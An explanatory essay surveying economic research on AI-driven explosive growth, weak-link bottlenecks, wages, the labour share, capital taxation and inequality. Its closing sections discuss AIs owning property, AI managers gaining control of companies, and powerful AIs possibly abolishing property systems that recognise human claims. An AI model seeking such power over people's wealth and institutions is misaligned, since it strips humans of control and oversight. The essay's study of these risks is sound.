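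Growth depends a lot on whether resources run short. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, and he finds that poorer ores would barely slow growth. Oil is a bigger problem. Building four times today's capital stock with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. An economy that switched to electricity from solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

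Energy sets a more distant limit. Trammell and Korinek point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, which leaves room for about twelve doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every 18 months would reach that limit in under twenty years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) similarly concludes that electricity demand growing at 15% a year would exhaust all of the Earth's energy sources within decades. After that, growth would have to move into space, where *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that over a billion times more solar energy is available, enough for another thirty doublings. These limits allow a period of explosive growth, though a short one by historical standards.

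Biology offers some evidence that fast copying is physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes and duckweed that doubles in under two days. Duckweed is the better comparison because it lives on sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, while the bacterium needs rich food that something else has made. But neither has to produce anything as intricate as an advanced chip.

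One reader's main objection to Binder's technical account was that money probably could not quickly double the chip industry, which is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital the economy would need, but said he had not studied the question in detail. His averages could easily hide a bottleneck in chip production.

The one-year figure also applies to an economy that has already reorganised around heavy industry. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time, and that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, though people still do most of the work of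 building them.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth, and the objections

These results are about physical output, which differs from GDP. If machines made cars and houses almost free, those goods would count for little in GDP, and growth would depend more on whatever remained expensive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links like these to delay the large gains.

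In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson examines whether the growth of world GDP could become explosive before 2100. He relies partly on the feedback loop between output and ideas, and partly on the fact that ordinary growth models, built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century, also produce explosive growth once capital can substitute well enough for labour. The second argument does not depend on any particular view of the ancient world.

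He answers many objections. One is that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, and he replies that growth has moved outside its earlier range before. Another is that some of the models imply infinite output, which is impossible. He notes that any model applies only within limits, and that other models produce explosive growth without reaching infinity. A third is that past automation didn't speed up growth, but that automation was partial. In the models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, while automating every task, or continually automating new ones, can raise it permanently.

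Davidson takes practical bottlenecks more seriously. Regulators might restrict AI, experiments take time, and people may be slow to adopt new products. He replies that the incentives to remove such obstacles would be huge, that one willing country would be enough, that large economies have grown by 10% a year, and that people manage firms that grow by 30% a year. The last two comparisons are weaker than they look, because countries that grew by 10% were mostly copying technology that existed elsewhere, and a fast-growing firm can hire workers and buy parts from an economy that is growing more slowly.

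The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) makes a more basic criticism of Davidson's report and a similar paper. It argues that runaway growth in these models depends on a "knife edge", because growth eventually settles down if returns to capital diminish even slightly. Assuming that returns don't diminish therefore amounts to assuming the conclusion. This is a good argument against infinite output but a poor one against 30% growth, because in Trammell and Korinek's version with scarce land, returns diminish and growth is still more than ten times faster.

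Another objection in the same critique is that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. But in Binder's calculation, consumption can double every 20 months along with everything else. He estimates that giving the whole world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings before demand becomes a serious question. Trammell and Korinek find that, under standard assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. It could if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. This is hard to rule out, because nobody has seen how people behave at a hundred times today's income.

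Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Together these give an overall chance of more than 10%, though elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30%. Progress in AI since 2021 is a reason to raise the first estimate, but a much weaker reason to raise the second, which depends largely on bottlenecks that Davidson says he had spent very little time thinking about.

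## Automated research, and the tasks that slow growth down

Economists who expect slower growth focus on the bottlenecks that Davidson spent little time on. Most of them accept that growth could be explosive if machines did everything, as in Hanson's model, where the economy grows by 45% a year. But they doubt that machines will do everything soon, and they expect the remaining tasks to slow growth.

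### How slow tasks limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. Growth and capital's share of income were both roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, but an older model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira implies that both should have kept rising. In that model, machines take over one task after another, and output per worker grows in the long run at g / (1 − α), where g is the rate of technical progress and α is capital's share. Each newly automated task raises α, which raises growth. If g is 1%, for example, raising α from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%.

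Their solution uses an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, such as many services, tend to grow. Economists call this the cost disease. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

The key number is again an elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks rather than between capital and labour. If it is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is the elasticity and y is the amount done of each task, and all tasks have equal weight, then

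output = (average of y^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this is 1 divided by the average of 1/y. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey in ten equal stages, where y is the speed of each stage. If five stages become instantaneous, the journey takes half as long, so the average speed only doubles. If nine do, it rises tenfold. Likewise, output doubles if half of all tasks become free, and rises tenfold if 90% do.

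This assumes that the people who used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gains are much larger:

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
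| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

So the weak-link results depend heavily on whether a displaced accountant can become a decent nurse or electrician. People who quote the results as if they followed from the elasticity alone miss this.

The slow tasks also take up a growing share of spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, if machines cut the cost of half of all tasks by 99%, those tasks fall from 50% of spending to about 9%. Capital's share of income therefore rises when machines take over new tasks but falls when the tasks they already do get cheaper. Aghion and colleagues show that these effects can cancel out, so that growth stays steady and capital's share stays well below 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

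### When machines do the research

Automating research might get round this limit, because new ideas can improve the slow tasks too. Economists usually describe research with an equation like the one that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

A is the stock of ideas, R is the input to research, and ν is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. For ideas to grow steadily, research input has to grow (1 − φ)/λ times as fast. Korinek and colleagues take a value of 3.1 for this ratio from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, so 1% more research eventually yields about 0.32% more ideas. As long as people do the research, its growth depends on the number of researchers, which is limited by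 the supply of people.

Suppose that machines do all the research and the economy pays for them out of its output. That restores the old loop between output and ideas, with machines in place of extra people. The effect on growth depends on the product of two numbers. The first is the long-run percentage gain in output from 1% more ideas, which is about 1/(1 − α), because extra output pays for extra capital. The second is the percentage gain in ideas from 1% more research. Growth accelerates without limit if the product is above 1, but settles down if it is below 1, because each round of the loop then adds less than the one before.

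α is now about 0.4, so the first number is 1.67 and the product is 0.54. Automating research alone would therefore speed growth up for a while but would not make it run away. The product passes 1 when capital's share of production reaches about 68%. If machines do all production, α is 1, the first number has no upper limit, and growth runs away however hard ideas are to find. These thresholds are rough, since the figure of 3.1 is an average for the whole American economy, and ideas for better AI software might be much easier or harder to find.

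They also take α as fixed. With weak links, α falls as the machines' work gets cheaper, which weakens the loop. Research also has weak links, such as experiments that need a person in the laboratory. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the cost disease can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of research. They add that AI could conceivably slow or end growth if innovation still needs some human researchers and AI makes it easier for rivals to take business from them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) restates the condition for explosive growth in this framework, which is that AI must completely automate the production of both goods and ideas.

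### How much automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation has contributed to growth in American private business since 1950. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as workers, so the firm gains nothing from the switch at first. It gains later because machines improve faster than people. They estimate that machines' productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with the same improvements in machines.

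Both sides of the argument can cite this result. It means that automation has been responsible for most growth, but also that seventy years of it only kept the American economy growing at its usual rate of about 2% a year.

The estimate depends on the share of tasks that machines had taken over in each period, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti got their figures by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic". They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

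Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Their best evidence that it is low comes from computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. Computing got cheaper faster than people found new uses for it, as the cost disease predicts. But those computers could do only certain kinds of task. In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a machine that kept moving into new tasks could take a rising share of income.

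They then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where productivity has grown by 12.8% a year, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

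Jones and Tonetti describe an explosion around 2060 as notably slow. It is slower than some people at AI companies expect, but it would easily count as the explosive growth before 2100 that Davidson was asking about. Jones and Tonetti also warn in the March version of their paper that its numbers may change. An earlier draft, as quoted in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), put output 4% higher by 2040 and a detectable explosion some time after 2100.

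Jones makes the case less formally in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). Computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation from the essay in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%. The formula above gives the same result with an elasticity of 0.2 if nobody changes jobs. If the displaced workers could do the remaining work equally well, output would more than double at the same elasticity.

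Jones also thinks weak links could bring the dangers forward while delaying the benefits. In Jones's example, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones, Sacher, Cotter and McCrory put these ideas into a model of the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies McCrory as an Anthropic economist. Jones, a Stanford professor, also wrote the essay and co-wrote both earlier papers, so the agreement among these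 works is not independent.

The model divides jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI can take over their tasks. AI has no effect on all other occupations, such as construction and nursing assistance, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year.

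All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, that AI can affect 14% of the economy's tasks and that people use it for about a tenth of that work. They differ in the values chosen for 2030, and none is assigned a probability.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
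| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
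| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment overall | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, AI directly raises productivity by about 3%, which is labour's share of income (0.6) times the share of work done with AI (0.12) times the gain on that work (0.45 in logarithms). The rest of the 8.3% rise in GDP comes from investment, since higher returns attract 14% more capital.

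The results therefore depend on how readily investors supply that capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32% higher with the authors' preferred setting, 21% higher if capital responds only a third as strongly, and 43% higher if its supply is unlimited. The average wage is even more sensitive, ranging from 9% below its no-AI level to 30% above.

Even in the extreme scenario, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their combined earnings and other workers gain nearly the same amount, so the whole increase in GDP goes to the owners of capital.

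Automated research has little effect in any of the scenarios. The model sets the share of GDP spent on research in advance for each year, so AI adds to research only by making the economy bigger. If GDP is 5% higher, ideas grow at most 5% faster, which means 1.05% a year rather than 1%. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would have been. The paper calls this "likely a lower bound", because better ideas never make AI more capable in the model. Any gains from AI improving AI must be built into the assumption about how productive AI becomes, so we can't use the model to find out whether automated research would set off runaway growth.

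Even if growth reached 15% in 2030, it might not stay there until 2035. The model stops at 2030, and it limits AI to cognitive tasks, which make up 62% of work. Once machines were doing most of those tasks, growth could slow again.

### What the American public expects

The same team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

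About a quarter of respondents said that AI can already build and maintain a software product. 52% expect it to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030, and 39% expect it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, though 40% think it never will. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40% of what it can do. The median respondent also expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary job search today.

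From these answers, the model calculates a median GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030 and growth of 5.3%, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranges from 3% to 10%. Respondents weren't asked for their own growth forecasts, and the figures cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. Oddly, the median respondent expects AI to be more capable than in the substantial scenario but to replace workers less often.

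### The argument over double-digit growth

Some people in the AI industry expect much more, and Moll and Imas (2026) collect examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, which seems uncharitable, since two doublings in a decade require growth of only about 15% a year.

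The economists Moll and Imas, writing in a personal capacity, call themselves extremely bullish on AI's abilities but think annual growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast. They recommend asking first how much richer people will be. Most people would consider it a dramatic change if the economy doubled in 15 years, which takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

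They grant that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion. But they argue that double-digit growth in practice requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on things that still need human contact, messy work or scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
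- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first two seem to matter most, and both repeat the weak-link argument. The fifth is not necessary for double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% although research contributes almost nothing and there are no new robots. The one-year doubling time in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* doesn't depend on it either. Including it in the list therefore makes double-digit growth look less likely than it is.

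A better reply to the weak-link case is that automation can produce very fast growth long before it is complete. *AI and explosive growth redux*, by Potlogea and Ho, draws on GATE, a model the research group Epoch AI released in 2025. In GATE, growth can exceed 20% once machines have taken over 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires them to take over 50–70% of tasks.

This can be compatible with weak links, because they limit how much output a given amount of automation can add, but not how fast firms automate. By the arithmetic above, with an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if 30% of tasks become free and the workers move to the rest. If that took forty years, growth would be less than 2 percentage points higher, which few people would call an explosion. If it took four years, the economy would grow by about 19% a year.

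The dispute is therefore largely about speed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor's response to Jones, says so directly. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what the post describes as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey attributes more of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

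Moll and Imas's argument seems strong for the next few years. Factories, hospitals and building sites change slowly, and even the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly a third of all work, requires AI use to spread very rapidly from today's level. Their argument is weaker for the end of their 15-year window, because by then AI could have automated much of engineering and robot design, and the tasks that are slow now might have become faster.

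### Evidence that would tell the two sides apart

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. Better AI models alone will therefore not settle the disagreement. An economist who expects hard-to-automate tasks to limit growth can see AI prove many theorems and still forecast 3% growth.

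How widely people use AI, and how much it helps, would be more informative. The three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so low growth until then would be little evidence for or against any of them. After that, surveys of firms would show a rise in AI's share of all work from about 1% toward 12% or 30% well before anyone could be sure that the growth rate had changed.

AI's share of national income would be a more direct test of weak links. If AI spreads throughout the economy but its share of income stays small or falls, as happened with computers after 2000, the slow tasks are limiting output. If the share keeps rising while AI gets cheaper, machines are taking over new tasks faster than the tasks they already do lose value. An investment boom could distort this measure for several years, because spending on data centres can far exceed what their customers pay.

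It would also help to know where displaced workers go. In normal times, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one outside cognitive work. If that share rose without large pay cuts, the gains from automation would be closer to those in the "workers move" columns in the table above.

Both sides expect faster progress in software, so the question for research is whether discoveries speed up only in mathematics and software or also in fields that need laboratories and clinical trials.

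Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Losing the bet would be strong evidence against the weak-link account of the near future, but winning would be much weaker evidence for it, since even Jones and Tonetti's explosive simulation doesn't reach infinite income until around 2060.

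## Wages, ownership and who receives the income

Fast growth would not by itself make most people richer. Most households live mainly on wages. If machines did nearly all the work, those households would depend on what they owned or on what others gave them.

### A smaller share can still mean higher pay

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, provided that output per hour of work grows enough. If the share falls from 60% to 50%, output per hour has to rise by 20% to keep wages level. Offsetting the same ten-point loss takes much more growth when the share is already low. If it falls from 20% to 10%, output per hour has to double.

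The American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) argue that falls like this have raised wages. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the declining labour share. They estimate that a slight rise in the share in eleven other rich countries between 1995 and 2021 held wage growth back by about 6%.

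Their theorem shows that in a competitive economy where doubling both capital and labour doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. More automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level and lowers them when it is below. Autor and Kausik estimate that all twelve countries are above it. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%. Using American averages, their formula gives a turning point at a labour share of roughly a fifth.

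These estimates look fragile because they depend on the unit in which capital is measured. The largest term in the formula is the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars for the United States. If capital were measured in thousands of dollars, with the same elasticity of substitution, the formula would imply that a lower labour share reduces American wages rather than raising them. The estimates therefore can't be used to locate the turning point. Even so, a falling labour share is not evidence of falling wages. Autor and Kausik add that their result fails if the share falls because firms have gained market power, since workers then lose income without an offsetting gain in output.

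### Wages set by the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that people still earn a wage even when labour's share of income falls to zero. The paper assumes that computers can do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy or food, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth cannot continue without more of it. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

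A worker's pay then depends on how much computing the worker saves. If replacing an electrician takes $30 of computing an hour, an electrician can earn $30 an hour, because hiring one frees that computing for something else. Wages keep falling with the price of computers in Hanson's model, but they level off in Restrepo's because an extra unit of computing always adds at least a certain amount to output, which sets a minimum price for computing.

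The labour share still tends to zero, because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not, though on Restrepo's figures this could take a while. He puts the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all those computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would require 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power. If computing power doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, and labour's share would then roughly halve with each further doubling. If machines can do a person's work with much less computing than a brain uses, the share would fall sooner.

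Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before machine intelligence. If a cross-section of workers moved to a region without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before AI. If the economy is already efficient, the move can't raise total output, so these workers must have been contributing at least that much where they were. In a competitive market, they are paid what they contribute.

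Restrepo notes that the argument fails if production needs any other scarce input. Workers in the AI-free region would have to bid against the machine economy for land and energy. Wages and land rents combined would still rise, but wages alone could fall. So the guarantee covers workers who own land but not those who rent it. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

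The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group. If computing power limits automation, workers have time to move out of each task as machines take it over. But if the limit is a lack of good enough software, machines can take over a task as soon as the software works, and wages can drop suddenly.

The principle of comparative advantage, which some people find reassuring, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It implies that people could find work at *some* wage, but not that the wage would cover food and rent.

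### When wages collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe how wages depend on whether investment in machines keeps up with automation. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. While there are plenty of machines for those tasks, people do only the work that machines can't do, and earn a premium for it. If automation gets ahead of investment, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do. People then do some of those tasks too, and because they compete directly with machines, everybody's wage falls to what a machine earns.

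The outcome depends on how quickly the remaining human-only tasks disappear. If some always remain, the settings that Korinek and Suh use for their simulations imply the following long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that only people can do | Wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 12% | 12% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Wages collapse, then stay flat |

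The first row resembles the past century. The other growth rates are very high because capital in this model can multiply very fast, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. Faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them. With more investment, automation can go faster before it starts to hurt them.

If no tasks are left that only humans can do, wages collapse however much people save. In a scenario where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. In a five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. With these settings, wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level and stay there, while output grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment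 has caught up.

Scarce resources lower wages in Korinek and Suh's model. If 10% of income goes to a resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even when only 1% of the remaining human tasks are automated each year. This seems too pessimistic, because this version of the model assumes that technology never gets more out of the same resource. Technology has done so throughout the past two centuries, and wages have risen for most of that time even though land and minerals were scarce.

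### Breakaway from workers' savings

Workers' savings help fund automation, so automation that cuts their pay can reduce its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define breakaway as the point at which automation no longer needs workers' savings, because savings from the income of machines and other capital can pay for maintaining the machines and automating further.

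Suppose an economy produces 100, capital of all kinds earns 50, and its owners save 30% of that, or 15. If upkeep and further automation cost 18, the remaining 3 must come from workers' savings. Once capital earns more than 60, the owners' savings are enough on their own. Automation can bring this breakaway closer even when it lowers output, because it moves income from workers to the owners of machines.

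Breakaway does not necessarily lower pay. In this model, adding machine workers raises the total income of human workers if the elasticity of substitution between machine and human workers is below 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is a third, the threshold is 3, so people can gain even from machine workers that are fairly close substitutes for them.

Edhan and Hellman also show how average pay could make a shrinking job market look healthy. A job with five essential tasks needs a person until machines can do all five. If machines can do 90% of tasks, and the tasks are spread randomly across jobs, machines can fully take over only 59% of such jobs. Near full automation, the number of jobs left for people and their total pay can shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or even rises. That average leaves out people who no longer have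 jobs, just as the rising "productivity" of Leontief's last farm horses left out the horses no longer working. The model is purely theoretical and does not predict when breakaway would happen.

### Work that people want from other people

Wages could keep growing if people still wanted other people to provide some services. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce even if machines could do everything. Other likely examples are care, live performance and ceremonies such as weddings and funerals.

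How much demand for human services would help depends on the share of income that people spend on them. In one version of his model, Hanson gave human-only jobs 5% of output. If the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, output per worker would have to reach twelve times today's level before average pay recovered. That would take less than ten years if output per worker grew by 30% a year, but 84 years at 3%. If people spent 20% of their income on human services, output per worker would only need to triple.

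Today's spending is a poor guide to that share. A nurse comforts patients but also changes their dressings, and we don't know how much people would pay for the comfort alone. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if the machine version of a service is a good enough alternative, even if it isn't identical, people won't shift their spending toward the human version as the machine version gets cheap.

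Restrepo is sceptical of the "human touch". He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from much better medical care because a machine provided it. Surely few would, but this argument works best where people mainly want a result, and less well for a funeral or a football match, where much of the value comes from the human participants.

Restrepo also holds that pay in such work can never exceed the cost of having a machine do it. This follows from his assumption that enough computing can make up for any lack of human touch. If some customers won't accept a machine at any price, pay has no such ceiling and can rise as those customers get richer.

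Demand for human services also depends on how income is distributed. A million comfortable families might hire a million music teachers between them, but one person with the same total wealth could hardly use that many. If wealth became very concentrated, this demand might shrink just when people most needed the work.

### Living on a small share of a vast economy

On an optimistic view, people could live on what they own, as many retirees do. An economy growing 30% a year would be about 700 times as large after 25 years. If humans still owned enough capital to receive 5% of the income, they would receive about 35 times the world's entire output today. Even Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, accepts that almost everyone might live in abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrank toward zero.

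But these are averages, and most people own very little. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Poorer families' wealth is largely in their homes. Trammell and Patel expect these homes to gain little value from automation, because an old house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots or computers.

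Trammell and Patel build on the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. If machines can use the hammers, this limit disappears.

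Inequality might then stop changing, according to an argument summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can move up by working, and if everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. Trammell and Patel instead expect inequality to keep growing, because some people will always save more than others and the best investments are often closed to small investors. Privately held firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently.

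Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with cheap labour. Natural resources would not make up for this soon, since their share of world income is small.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, preferably global, with especially high taxes on large inheritances. They admit it would slow growth, because growth in an economy run by machines depends on saving. Taxing inheritances should do less harm, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

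Owners could also move their capital more easily to avoid taxes. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital, and when one raises its tax on capital, owners send all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as its rival in around a decade. If capital earns 100%, this will take a year. A country that attracted capital this quickly could soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

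Preventing poverty and limiting inequality are separate problems. If world output were a hundred times today's, sharing 1% of it equally would give everyone today's average income. A single country could probably afford such a payment without a global agreement, although countries with little capital would need help from others. The global tax is needed for the more ambitious aim of stopping wealth from becoming ever more concentrated.

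Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare many proposals and reach a similar conclusion about what to tax. They expect most income to go eventually to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. Policies that share out this income are therefore the most likely to reduce inequality, either by giving everyone some capital or by taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

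### Machines that own property

Trammell and Patel assume that people own the machines. In a dual economy, AIs would also own property and trade with people. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses giving AI agents many of the rights of adult humans, including self-ownership and the right to make contracts. An AI that could own property would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. But income that went to independent AIs would be lost to everyone else. Growiec and colleagues note that, for a country's residents, this is no different from income that goes to foreign owners.

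Beren argues that humans' share of wealth and power would steadily shrink in such an economy, as that of Europe's landed aristocracy did. Landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, but the highest returns came from factories and railways, which other people mostly built. Investors today can diversify through index funds, but these leave out most start-ups, where much of the growth would be. Managers also know more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would have a larger advantage. People could therefore lose control of companies well before they lost ownership of them.

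Beren adds that small losses compound. If 1% of humanity's share passes to AIs in each round of investment, people own only half of the economy after 69 rounds. This assumes that nothing passes back, which seems too strong. But AIs' share would also grow if they saved more of their returns than people did. Suppose that AIs own a tenth of all capital, that all capital earns 30% a year, and that AIs reinvest everything while people spend a third of their returns. AIs would own half of all capital after about 27 years. By then, people's capital would be worth about 140 times as much as at the start.

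People could lose most of their influence over the economy while becoming enormously rich. The main limit on what they could buy would be whatever remains scarce. If AIs bid up the price of land or energy, people might be able to afford plenty of manufactured goods but struggle to pay for somewhere to live. Owning land would protect them from this better than owning a share of everything else.

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about whether historical elites kept their wealth. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that we notice the royal families that survived, and pointed to the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty. The comparison is also imperfect because an aristocrat who lost his rents could still work for wages, while people in this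 scenario could not.

### Who would enforce the property rights

All of these calculations assume that shareholders' claims will still be honoured. Another reader of Beren's essay asked why very powerful AIs would keep a property system they disliked, when they could abolish it or replace it with one that did not recognise human claims. The reader added that most people would probably find the distribution of wealth grossly unfair, so humans would also try to change the system.

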